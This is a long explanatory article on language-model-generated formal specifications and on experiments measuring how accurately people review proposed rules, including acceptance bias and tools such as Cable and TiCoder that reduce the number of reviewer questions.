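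One of their examples shows how this can happen, although the program in it is correct. The requirement describes a diamond-shaped figure that starts as one cell and grows at each step by adding all the cells that touch its sides. The program counts the cells with the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition matches the formula.

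Now suppose the programmer had forgotten to add the 1. A model that copied the faulty formula would again get an immediate proof. The program would return 4 cells for the second figure instead of 5, and the specification would require 4.

The same pattern appears across the 500 correct programs. Frama-C proved 36.6% of GPT-5.5's specifications when the model was given only the code, 25.2% when it was given the code and the requirement, and 10.4% when it was given the requirement and only the function's name, inputs and output type. Specifications that follow the code closely are easier to prove, but following it closely is also how a bug in the code gets copied into the specification.

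The division between misled and weak specifications is less certain than the total of 33. Once a proof has passed, the program satisfies the specification, so a specification that copied the bug exactly should accept all the program's wrong outputs, which would make it "weak" under the published thresholds. The human check is somewhat reassuring because the people and the software both labelled 19 of the 50 specifications misled and 6 weak.

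Models can copy bugs into tests as well. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which model-written tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the models worked from faulty code.

### Repair rounds

Wang and colleagues also tried a more elaborate procedure in which the model first worked out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then wrote the full specification while seeing the code. It then had up to three rounds to revise the specification using Frama-C's results, and a language model decided whether another revision was needed.

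| GPT-5.5 | Correct programs: proof passed (of 500) | Faulty programs: specification classed as correct (of 903) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 126 | 235 |
| Requirement first, then code | 110 | 256 |
| The same, with repair rounds | 166 | 251 |

Repair helped considerably when the program was correct, because a failed proof then meant that the specification needed work. When the program was faulty, the proof might fail because of the bug, and revising the specification could then make it worse. GPT-5.5 produced its highest number of faithful specifications after the first round and fewer after later rounds. The two weaker models gained from repair on faulty programs, and across all three models the share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29%. The numbers of wrong, misled and weak specifications did not fall consistently.

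All these results come from models whose thinking mode Wang and colleagues switched off to keep the answers short. A model that reasoned first might notice that the code doesn't match the requirement. The models that Zhang and Zhai tested did reason first and still wrote many incomplete rules, but that experiment used working code, so it could not measure how often bugs misled them. The contest programs were also short, averaging 33 lines, and their requirements were clearer than most in industry.

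### How much a passed proof is worth

A proof can pass because the specification contains the same bug as the program. How often this happens depends on how many of the programs are faulty. GPT-5.5's specifications passed for 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs were faulty, about one in eight passed proofs would be for a faulty program. For GPT-5.4-mini, whose rates were 14.6% and 9.2%, the share would be nearly two in five.

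Even when faulty code is simple, a specification for it can pass, because almost any true statement about simple code is easy to prove. Of the 72 faulty programs without branches or loops, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a passing specification for 29, and GPT-5.5 did so for 9.

A judgment in ordinary language was better evidence than a passed proof in this experiment. Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, in which a model describes the program's state step by step in words and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. GPT-5.5, using this method on 557 of the programs, approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half the programs were faulty, about one approval in fifteen would be for a faulty program. The method used over four times as much text as writing a specification with one prompt, and it produces no rule that anyone can recheck after the code changes.

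One way to reduce copying is to hide the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) proposes having one model read the code and describe what it is meant to do, then giving only that description to the model that writes the tests. The description can still contain the bug, but a person could read it before the tests are written. Hiding the code also seems to worsen results, since the detection rate on Defects4J and the proof rate on the C programs were both lower without it.

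Trusted examples can catch a copied bug without hiding anything. In the diamond problem, one trusted example (the second figure has 5 cells) shows that a specification requiring 4 is unsound. But this works only if the program gets the example wrong. A rule that copied the behaviour of ChatGPT's faulty `common` would pass all of HumanEval's original tests, and only a case like `[6, 8, 1]` would expose it.

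## How well people judge proposed specifications

Software cannot screen out every bad rule, so a person has to read the remaining ones and decide which to accept. Three experiments, with different kinds of rules and reviewers, measured how often people decide correctly. In all three, people recognised correct rules more reliably than incorrect ones, a tendency called acceptance bias.

### Students judging Daikon's rules

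In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave Daikon's output to 30 students in South Korea (11 graduate and 19 undergraduate). Each student worked on one of three small Java classes, representing a stack, a matrix and a polynomial. Daikon had inferred between 84 and 127 rules for each class from 1,000 random tests. The researchers removed the preconditions because a tester cannot know which inputs the programmer meant to allow.

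To find out which rules were correct, the researchers ran 100,000 random tests, then a second test program for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then examined the remaining rules by hand. Between 17% and 35% of the rules for each class were incorrect.

The students first studied the class and wrote five rules of their own. They then marked each of Daikon's rules as correct or incorrect, or left it blank. They worked on paper, so they could not run the code, and they had only 35 or 60 minutes, which allowed between 24 and 42 seconds per rule. The researchers told them to assume the code was right, so they had to decide whether each rule was true of the code, but not whether it was what anybody wanted.

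| Group and class | Correct rules misjudged | Incorrect rules misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, stack | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| Graduates, matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduates, polynomial | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| Undergraduates, stack | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Undergraduates, matrix | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Undergraduates, polynomial | 31.7% | 45.3% |

Each row is based on only three to seven students, and their results varied widely. Among the undergraduates with the polynomial class, one recognised 7% of the incorrect rules and another 86%. The individual percentages are therefore rough, but acceptance bias appears in every row and was statistically significant in both groups.

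Students rejected up to a third of the correct rules, each of which might have caught a bug later. This surprised the researchers, who had expected students to reject a rule only if they could think of a case that breaks it. The results also contradicted a more favourable user study by Nimmer and Ernst, whose participants had a proof tool to help them.

More than 80% of the students misjudged a small group of incorrect rules. One of these concerned the `top` method of a stack class, which returns the item at the top of the stack, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon proposed that the method returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is wrong because a program can push a null onto the stack and read it back. Daikon's tests had not done this, and few students thought of it. Staats and colleagues suggest that such rules match what readers expect, and only an unusual case contradicts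 them.

Students misread other rules because of their notation. One rule, that a matrix stores the same array the caller supplied, looks trivially true but fails when the caller supplies null. This is because the comparison function that Daikon used in the rule treats null as unequal to everything, including null. The students had a printout of that function but would have needed to read it closely to notice the problem.

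Removing a few troublesome kinds of rule would not solve the problem, because most of the rules that caused errors misled only some students. No group had more than six correct or six incorrect rules that every student misjudged.

### Programmers judging rules from a language model

Kaufman and Murali gave their participants much more time. The 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, spent over two minutes on an average question. The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition, from the collection of GPT-written postconditions that Endres and colleagues had built for HumanEval. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct result, so every incorrect postcondition was unsound.

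Each programmer judged ten rules. For each rule, they saw the function's docstring and code, which they were to assume was right, and in most cases a plain-language comment explaining the rule. They judged 73.9% of the correct rules correctly, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong, roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not show which judgments to recheck.

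The widest gap was for `common`. Some 92% of the programmers who saw the membership rule accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw the counting rule noticed that it was incorrect:

```python
ret == sorted([x for x in l1 if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])
```

The counting rule survives a comparison with the docstring, phrase by phrase:

| Docstring | Matching part of the rule | Does it do what the docstring asks? |
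|---|---|---|
| "sorted" | `sorted(...)` | Yes |
| "common elements" | `x in l1 if x in l2` | Yes |
| "unique" | `ret.count(x) == 1` | No, because it counts copies in the result, not in `l1` |

The lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` expose the error, because the rule keeps both copies of 1 from `l1` and so rejects the correct result, `[1]`.

The pattern reversed for `match_parens`, a function that decides whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that every bracket has a partner. Most programmers (82%) recognised that the incorrect rule was wrong, but only 18% recognised that the correct one was right. About 82% therefore rejected the rule whether it was correct or not, just as about nine in ten had accepted either rule for `common`. For both functions, the answers hardly depended on which rule people saw.

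These figures for single functions are unreliable because only about 14 people judged each rule. The 10% who caught the counting rule were probably one or two people. Kaufman and Murali also picked out these functions for their extreme results, so the gaps would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated. The overall difference between 73.9% and 49.0% is much more reliable, although the researchers designed the experiment to test the comments and decided to study this difference only after they noticed it.

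The programmers also rated how fully each rule described the function. Kaufman and Murali compared the ratings of correct rules with the share of faulty programs that each rule catches. The correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness. That seems too strong, since the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. A reviewer whose sense of completeness is this weak could easily accept the membership rule without noticing that the empty list satisfies it.

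### Rules that allow too much

A robot's rules can also permit behaviour that nobody wants. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice this in rules written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed. Most of the 62 participants came from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

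Each participant saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. A rule restricted the blue team's moves. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- Every plan that obeys the rule wins.
- Some plan that obeys the rule loses.
- No plan can obey the rule.

Participants judged 30 cases each and were right 45% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Half of the rules in the full set were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

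Most of the errors were on rules that allowed a loss. Wrong answers clearly outnumbered right ones for these rules, but right answers outnumbered wrong ones for valid rules. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan shows only that a rule permits success. A reviewer has to consider every plan the rule permits to show that it guarantees success.

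Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the review people would do in practice, because participants compared each rule with a goal rather than with existing code. But the goal was unusually clear, since a plan either wins the game or does not, while an intention such as completing a task safely is harder to define.

### Misreading temporal logic

Some reviewers may reason well about a rule they have misread. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand formulas in linear temporal logic, an older and simpler relative of signal temporal logic that treats time as a sequence of steps. In three of their four rounds, participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. The participants were students on a logic course, except in one round with 29 researchers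 who already knew the notation.

Students misread the word "until" in two ways. In the formula "*x* until *y*", *x* has to hold up to the moment *y* happens, and *y* has to happen eventually. Half of the students in one round, and 9 of 11 in another, thought that *y* did not have to happen. Others thought that *x* has to stop holding when *y* happens, which the formula does not require.

For example, the rule that a robot arm does not lift the cup until the cupboard is open also means, when written as a formula, that the cupboard must eventually be opened. A reviewer who misses this could accept the rule for a robot that sometimes has nothing to put away, and a checker would then report a violation on every run in which the cupboard stays shut. Another reviewer might reject the rule, wrongly thinking that it forces the arm to lift the cup as soon as the cupboard opens.

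Participants also added or ignored the word "always". The formula "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later" applies only to the first step, because it does not contain "always". Several people, including four of the researchers, read it as applying every time the light is on.

Some people made a subtler mistake with "eventually". To require that the red light be on exactly once, they wrote a formula that means "eventually, the light is on and stays off from the next step", which permits the light to flash any number of times beforehand. In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found the same mistake among 14 people, some of them experts. A reviewer with this misconception would presumably accept the formula from a model.

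The two studies measured errors in reading and in writing formulas:

| Participants | Errors in describing formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| First study, students | 23–24% | 47% |
| First study, researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Later study, novices | 39–48% | 63–66% |
| Later study, experts | 20% | 34% |

In every row, people made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. This supports having software propose rules and people review them, though the comparison is loose because the questions in each column were different. But even without acceptance bias, an expert who misreads one formula in five will sometimes approve a rule that doesn't mean what they think it does.

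Acceptance bias also seems to affect these simpler tasks. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the first study's questions about whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula. Participants found it harder to recognise sequences that violated a formula than those that satisfied it.

### Why people accept incorrect rules

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may defer to the tool that proposed the rule, and cite earlier research in which people accepted incorrect code suggestions. But deference cannot easily explain why programmers rejected a correct rule for `match_parens`, since it came from the same kind of model as the others. It also cannot explain the errors about whether a sequence satisfies a formula, because researchers wrote those questions. None of these experiments showed participants identical rules and told half the participants that a person had written them, which would test deference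 directly.

Another explanation is effort. Reviewers must find a counterexample to reject a rule with confidence, but they can accept it simply because they haven't found one. The response times fit this explanation. Programmers who recognised an incorrect rule took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. For correct rules, right and wrong answers took about the same time, 103 and 108 seconds. This doesn't prove that more time would help, because careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

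Kaufman and Murali then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five rules each. The sessions suggest why people misdirect their effort. The programmers judged the rule incorrect in 29 of the 50 cases, and in 18 of those they worked through an example that broke it. But in 14 of the 18, they had already begun to doubt the rule and used the example to confirm their doubt. Few people would look for a counterexample to the counting rule, because each part of it seems to match a word in the docstring.

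Programmers most often raised doubts about a rule by comparing it with the function clause by clause. This works when the rule leaves something out. For the function `any_int`, for example, they noticed that the incorrect rule didn't require all the inputs to be whole numbers. It works less well when every clause is present but one of them does something unexpected.

Some programmers relied at least partly on intuition for 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong. Only 4 of the other 38 were wrong. Intuition may be a poor method, or people may resort to it when a rule is too hard for them. It is unclear from the sessions which explanation applies.

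The ten programmers got 39 of 50 judgments right (78%). In the main experiment, people judged the same rules correctly only about 56% of the time, after adjusting for the different mix of correct and incorrect rules. Explaining a judgment aloud may improve it, but the gap could also have other causes, since the group was small, the researchers had chosen functions with extreme results, and every rule came with an accurate comment.

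*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) followed up the flag-game experiment by trying to make reviewers put in the effort. The 55 participants played a simpler game and had only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some had to produce example runs before answering. They needed three runs that obeyed the rule and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid.

| Group | Correct answers |
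|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% |
| Examples required | 66% |
| Examples required, with software checking that they obeyed the rule | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The procedure also did little to counter the suspected cause of the errors. A person who looks only for winning plans can find three and call the rule valid. Only people who already doubted the rule had to produce a losing run. A stronger test would require everyone to spend some time trying to produce one.

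### Bias and lack of knowledge

Acceptance bias is only part of the problem, as a simple model of guessing can show. Suppose a reviewer knows the right answer for a share *k* of all rules and guesses the rest, accepting a share *g* of those. The reviewer then accepts these proportions:

- correct rules: *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*
- incorrect rules: (1 − *k*)*g*

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted 73.9% of the correct rules and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. In this model, the difference between those rates is *k*, so the programmers knew the answer 23% of the time. They accepted 66% (*g*) of the rules they were unsure about.

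If they had accepted half of those rules instead, they would have shown no bias, judging 61% of both the correct and the incorrect rules accurately. But because the experiment used equal numbers of each, they would have made exactly as many mistakes. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious might similarly lead them to reject more rules of both kinds without making them any better at telling correct rules from incorrect ones.

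Real reviewers do not simply either know the answer or guess, but the model is still useful for distinguishing two remedies. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid accepting incorrect rules can ask reviewers to be stricter, but to reduce the total number of mistakes, it has to give them information they lack.

### Experience, complexity and explanations

Two studies found little evidence that experienced reviewers are more accurate. Staats and colleagues compared students' accuracy with their grades and years of programming, and found no consistent correlation and none above 0.3. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that accuracy depended on general experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models.

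Knowing the notation seems to help with temporal logic. Researchers misread fewer formulas than students did, and in the flag game, people familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Those people were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods seldom practise finding ways to break a rule by hand, and that people trained in auditing or quality assurance might be better at it.

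Complexity also explained little. Staats and colleagues found no reliable difference between the small stack class and the larger mathematical ones, and neither a rule's length nor its operators predicted how many students misjudged it. In the flag game, longer and more deeply nested formulas led to slightly more errors, but the trend was not significant. The incorrect rules that Kaufman and Murali used were a little more complex than the correct ones, but this did not account for the difference in accuracy. However, all these rules were short enough for an experiment, and length might well matter when someone reviews a specification several pages long.

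The form of a rule may matter more. In Kaufman and Murali's data, the odds of a correct judgment were about twice as high for rules that checked a type or equated something with a calculation. The odds were lower for rules containing "if … then", like the clause in the Dafny specification that experts labelled "strong". The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

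If the pattern for calculations is real, rules of that form would be both easier to judge and more useful once accepted. They caught by far the larger share of faulty programs in the experiment by Endres and colleagues.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers given a plain-language comment explaining a rule were no more accurate overall than programmers without one. Kaufman and Murali had recorded a prediction beforehand that comments would help. They tested comments that matched the rule exactly, comments that were stricter or looser than the rule, and comments that were wrong. Even exact comments made no significant difference, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on rules that had them.

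Loose comments may be worse than no comments. For example, one comment on the membership rule described the result as sorted and containing shared elements, but omitted that it has no repeats. Programmers were right 54% of the time with loose comments and 63% of the time with no comment. This difference was not significant, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Programmers were also more confident with loose comments than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99).

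Siu and colleagues found much the same for temporal logic. They presented each rule as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Misunderstood symbols therefore cannot be the main reason for their errors. People also have to work out what a rule permits, even when it is written in English.

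### Older models and unfamiliar code

Kaufman and Murali tested rules from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They argue that their results should still apply because they studied people's abilities, not the models'. This is reasonable for any given rule. The counting rule, for example, would be just as hard to judge if a newer model had written it. But newer models may produce a different mixture of errors. If the obvious mistakes disappear first, the remaining ones will be harder to catch than the average mistake in this experiment. The researchers had already removed trivial rules and rules with syntax errors, so their sample may partly resemble the output of a better model.

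There is little direct evidence about how people judge newer specifications. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a tool that writes ACSL specifications with a language model. In its study, 17 graduate students rated specifications for 14 functions from 1 to 5, and they rated the tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. These ratings show that the specifications looked convincing, but incorrect specifications can look convincing too, and the students did not have to find any errors.

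Reviewers in all these experiments were also new to the material, whereas a developer who has maintained a stack class for years may know that other parts of the program push nulls onto it. Staats and colleagues counter that developers often maintain code they did not write and work under time pressure. Such unfamiliarity is increasingly common with code written by AI, which may have no human author who knows it well.

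Participants had little at stake. Siu and colleagues paid a small bonus for each correct answer, but a reviewer who approves a bad safety rule could cause an accident or lose a job. Higher stakes might make people look harder for counterexamples, but might also make them reject correct rules as a precaution.

Half of the rules in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were incorrect, which is also unrealistic. Someone reviewing a good model's output may see dozens of correct rules in a row and start accepting rules out of habit.

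### How many spurious rules remain after review

The measured rates make it possible to estimate how much review improves a list of candidates. If a share *s* of the list is spurious, the share of accepted rules that are spurious is:

0.510*s* ÷ (0.510*s* + 0.739(1 − *s*))

Arvan and colleagues judged 18% of Oca's rules and 76% of Daikon's to be spurious. Applying Kaufman and Murali's rates to 1,000 rules from each tool gives these results:

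| | 18% spurious | 76% spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 820 correct, 180 spurious | 240 correct, 760 spurious |
| One reviewer accepts | 606 correct, 92 spurious | 177 correct, 388 spurious |
| Spurious share of accepted rules | 13% | 69% |
| Two independent reviewers both accept | 448 correct, 47 spurious | 131 correct, 198 spurious |
| Spurious share of accepted rules | 9% | 60% |

Review by one person lowers the share of spurious rules from 18% to 13% for the better tool and from 76% to 69% for the worse one. Switching from the worse tool to the better one makes far more difference than adding a reviewer to either. Of the 302 rules that one reviewer rejects from the better tool's list, 214 are correct.

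Requiring two acceptances lowers the spurious share of accepted rules from 13% to about 9%, but it discards 45% of the correct rules. A majority vote among three reviewers would accept 83% of the correct rules, compared with 74% for one reviewer. But it would still accept about 51% of the spurious ones, because when each reviewer rejects about half of them, so does the majority. The spurious share of accepted rules would be 12%.

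These numbers are illustrative, because the rates come from different studies. Kaufman and Murali's programmers judged Python postconditions, whereas Oca and Daikon inferred their rules from Java programs. Many of Daikon's spurious rules, such as one that no list element is below −100, might be easier to reject. The calculation also assumes that reviewers accept the same share of spurious rules whether these make up 18%, 50% or 76% of the list.

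The experiment by Staats and colleagues allows a check within a single study, because the students judged rules whose error rates the researchers had measured. For the matrix class, the graduates' average rates would have lowered the spurious share from 18% to 7%, the largest proportional improvement among the six groups. For the stack class, the undergraduates' rates would have lowered it only from 35% to 30%. The estimates based on Kaufman and Murali's rates are therefore plausible, though some groups of reviewers would do considerably better.

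Time is another constraint. Kaufman and Murali recorded an average of about 134 seconds per question. At that rate, one person would need 37 hours to read 1,000 rules. Participants in their pilot began to lose attention after ten questions, so accuracy would probably fall long before the end of such a list.

A second reviewer also helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If nine in ten people accept the counting rule, a second reviewer will seldom catch what the first one missed. Suppose reviewers accept half of all spurious rules 90% of the time and the other half 12% of the time, which still averages 51%. Two reviewers would then both accept 41% of the spurious rules instead of 26%. If their judgments of correct rules stayed independent, 14% of the rules that both accepted would be spurious, slightly more than with one reviewer. If correct rules also varied in difficulty,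 the second reviewer would discard fewer of them and that share would be somewhat lower, but a second person who reads the rules in the same way would still add much less than the calculation for independent reviewers suggests.

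## Choosing which questions to put to reviewers

These tools propose far more rules than reviewers have time to check. On the six large Java projects that Arvan and colleagues used to choose Oca's prompt, Oca kept 20,518 candidates and Daikon kept 498,100. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question. At that rate, one person would need about 760 hours (19 working weeks) to review Oca's candidates and about 18,500 hours (more than nine working years) to review Daikon's.

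The programmers also rated each rule's completeness and their own confidence, so simply accepting or rejecting each rule might take less time. But even at 24 seconds per rule, the fastest pace that Staats and colleagues required of their students, reviewing Oca's list would take 137 hours.

Written explanations did not make Kaufman and Murali's programmers more accurate. Reviewers may gain more from having fewer questions to answer, or different ones.

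### Which rules to ask about first

In ten hours, a reviewer who spends 133.5 seconds on each rule could judge about 270 rules, or 1.3% of Oca's list. The order of the list therefore determines which rules the reviewer sees.

One option is to rank the rules by how likely they are to be valid, which the neural network that Hellendoorn and colleagues trained could do. This suits a reviewer who wants some correct rules quickly, but a valid rule can still be useless. Ranking by completeness avoids this problem. For `common`, it would put the exact rule, `ret == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`, ahead of the membership rule.

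Asking about stronger rules first can also reduce the number of questions. Any result that satisfies the exact rule also satisfies the membership rule, so a reviewer who accepts the exact rule doesn't need to judge the membership rule. If the reviewer rejects the stronger rule, the software has to bring back the weaker one, which may still be true. Daikon cannot do this because it removes implied rules before any review.

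Rejections carry over in the opposite direction, from a weaker rule to any stronger rule that implies it. A reviewer who rejects the rule that the result is never longer than `l1` has also rejected the rule that it is always shorter than `l1`.

These savings follow from logic and need no experiment, but they make each answer matter more. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a strong rule also accepts everything it implies without checking it.

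### Grouping similar examples

Reviewers spend some of their time judging repeated candidates. When one of Z3's authors judged 56 candidates from ClassInvGen, 22 repeated others on the list. Software that recognised the repeats could have cut the work by more than a third.

*Strauss* (Ammons, 2003) describes a tool of the same name that uses traces to infer rules about the order of calls, like the earlier tool that Ammons built with Bodík and Larus. To correct a faulty rule, an expert has to decide which traces show correct behaviour, and there can be tens of thousands of them. Ammons built another tool, Cable, that groups similar traces so the expert can judge many at once.

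One of Ammons's examples concerns two functions in the C language. `fopen` opens a file, which the program should later close with `fclose`. `popen` opens a connection to another program, which needs `pclose` instead. Suppose a faulty specification requires `fclose` in both cases. A checker that compares programs with it might report these nine traces as violations:

| Trace | Calls | What the expert should decide |
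|---|---|---|
| 1 | `popen`, `fread`, `fwrite`, `pclose` | Correct |
| 2 | `popen`, `fread`, `fread`, `pclose` | Correct |
| 3 | `popen`, `pclose` | Correct |
| 4 | `popen`, `fread` | Faulty: never closed |
| 5 | `fopen` | Faulty: never closed |
| 6 | `fopen`, `fwrite` | Faulty: never closed |
| 7 | `fopen`, `pclose` | Faulty: closed the wrong way |
| 8 | `fopen`, `fread`, `fread`, `pclose` | Faulty: closed the wrong way |
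| 9 | `fopen`, `fwrite`, `fwrite`, `pclose` | Faulty: closed the wrong way |

Cable groups the traces using concept analysis. It represents each trace by its steps through a small automaton, which in this example are the calls in the trace. A cluster contains all the traces that share a particular set of calls. The cluster for `fopen` contains traces 5 to 9, and the cluster for `popen` contains traces 1 to 4. Adding a call to the set gives a smaller cluster inside the larger one, so the cluster for `popen` and `pclose` contains only traces 1 to 3.

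The expert sees a summary of each cluster, such as an automaton that accepts its traces, and can label the whole cluster at once. All five traces in the `fopen` cluster are faulty, so the expert labels them with one decision. The `popen` cluster is mixed, so the expert moves down to `popen` with `pclose` and labels those three traces correct. The expert then labels trace 4, the only one left, making three decisions in total instead of nine. No cluster contains trace 4 alone, because concept analysis groups traces by shared calls and trace 4 differs from its neighbours only in lacking a call.

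*Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (2003) reports that using Cable took, on average, less than a third as many decisions as inspecting every trace, and in one case 28 instead of 224. Computing the clusters never took longer than about 22 seconds. The corrected specifications exposed 61 bugs in widely used programs for the X11 windowing system.

Labelling clusters may reduce the expert's time less than it reduces the number of decisions, since a cluster can take longer to understand than a single trace. A mistake also does more harm, because it mislabels every trace in the cluster. As a safeguard, Ammons suggests using the overlap between clusters: the expert can ask for a summary of all the traces in a cluster labelled faulty so far and check that it makes sense.

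Grouping can also help after a check. In *Beyond Code Reasoning*, Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026) describe SPECA, which uses language models to derive rules from a written specification and look for violations in programs. They applied it to ten programs for the Ethereum blockchain that must all follow the same specification. After an automatic screen, SPECA reported 72 possible violations. Several rules often pointed to the same fault, and grouping the reports by cause left 39. The share that matched a problem confirmed by the judges of a security contest rose from 26% to 49%. However, the researchers used the contest's list of problems to form the groups, and a reviewer of a new system would have no such list.

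They also traced 16 false alarms to their causes. Half arose because SPECA treated a trusted connection between two components as though an attacker could control it. Asking an expert just once which connections to trust could therefore prevent many false alarms.

### Asking about one part at a time

A reviewer can also divide a long specification into parts. For *AuXSpec*, one of the researchers reviewed 300 reference problems written in Lean, a proof assistant. Each problem had four components, including a postcondition and a sample implementation. The reviewer compared each component with the problem's description, using a fixed order and a set question for each one, and did not consult a model.

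The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the implementations correct revealed an error in one more. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, so the review's detection rate is unknown, even though 21 out of 22 looks much better than the results of the experiments in the previous section. The reviewer was also an expert who knew the project. No second group reviewed the same problems freely, so the effect of the fixed order is unknown.

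Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud sessions offer indirect support for reviewing in parts. Five of the postconditions in those sessions had each been judged correctly by at least 75% of people in the main experiment. For four of these, every programmer in the sessions compared the rule with the function clause by clause at least once. This suggests that people do well when a rule divides neatly into parts they can match to the function. However, the counting rule for `common` also divides neatly, and most people wrongly accepted it.

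### Asking about cases instead of rules

A reviewer can answer a question about a specific case, such as whether `common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4])` should return `[1]`, without reading any rule or the notation it is written in.

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, chooses such questions automatically. The idea appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested it on people. TiCoder uses the answers to choose between programs:

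1. The user describes a function in words, as in Lahiri's example, "Find the shared elements from two lists".
2. A language model writes several programs and several tests. Each test gives an input and a proposed output, which may be wrong.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs produce the proposed output.
4. It scores each test by how evenly the test divides the programs, then shows the user the test with the highest score.
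5. The user answers that the output is right, that it is wrong, or that the function is not meant to accept this input.
6. TiCoder discards every program that contradicts the answer. If the function is not meant to accept the input, it discards nothing.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 up to a set number of times. It then returns the tests that the user approved and the remaining programs, starting with those that pass the most tests.

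The score is the number of programs in the smaller group divided by the number in the larger one. Suppose the model has written five versions of `common`, of which three remove repeated values and two keep them:

| Proposed test | Programs that agree | Programs that disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]` | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| `common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]` | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

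All five programs give the same output on the test without repeats, so the user's answer would not help to choose between them. TiCoder therefore asks the user whether `[2, 2]` is right. It discards the two programs that keep repeats if the user says no, and the other three if the user says yes.

Questions that split the programs evenly are efficient because they remove many programs whatever the answer. If every question divided the programs in half, five answers would reduce 100 programs to about three. But TiCoder's questions can cover only differences between the programs it has. If all of them are based on the same misunderstanding, no answer will distinguish a good program from a bad one, although a rejected test would at least show the user that something is wrong.

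### The experiment with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited six people from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri describes them all as professional developers. Each person completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, participants saw five programs, four of them faulty, and had to say which, if any, was correct.

One assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked whether the outputs of two tests were right, and a third asked the participant to supply the outputs. The last two discarded programs that contradicted the answers, which left three or four if the answers were right.

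| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| "Is this output right?" | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| "What should the output be?" | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the workload participants reported.

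Discarding programs makes guessing only slightly easier. A person choosing at random would be right one time in five with five programs and one time in three with three. The tests may also have helped people understand the task. One participant who saw no tests struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they made up an example. Participants who had seen tests could use them to ask their questions.

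The result still rests on three short tasks, with about 15 answers for each assistant. The researchers also made sure that each task's tests would catch at least one faulty program, so the experiment does not show how people would fare with less informative questions.

For one task, the function had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]` correctly approved it, but of those who had to supply the answer, half gave 0 and half gave 3. If the tool had proposed 3, some people might well have approved that too, a possibility Fakhoury and colleagues raise. This would be the same acceptance bias that reviewers show towards rules.

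To try TiCoder on more problems, the researchers replaced the user with software that always answered correctly. These are the results for HumanEval, after they removed the examples from the docstrings:

| Model | Correct without questions | After one question | After five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 30% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63% | 78% | 81% |

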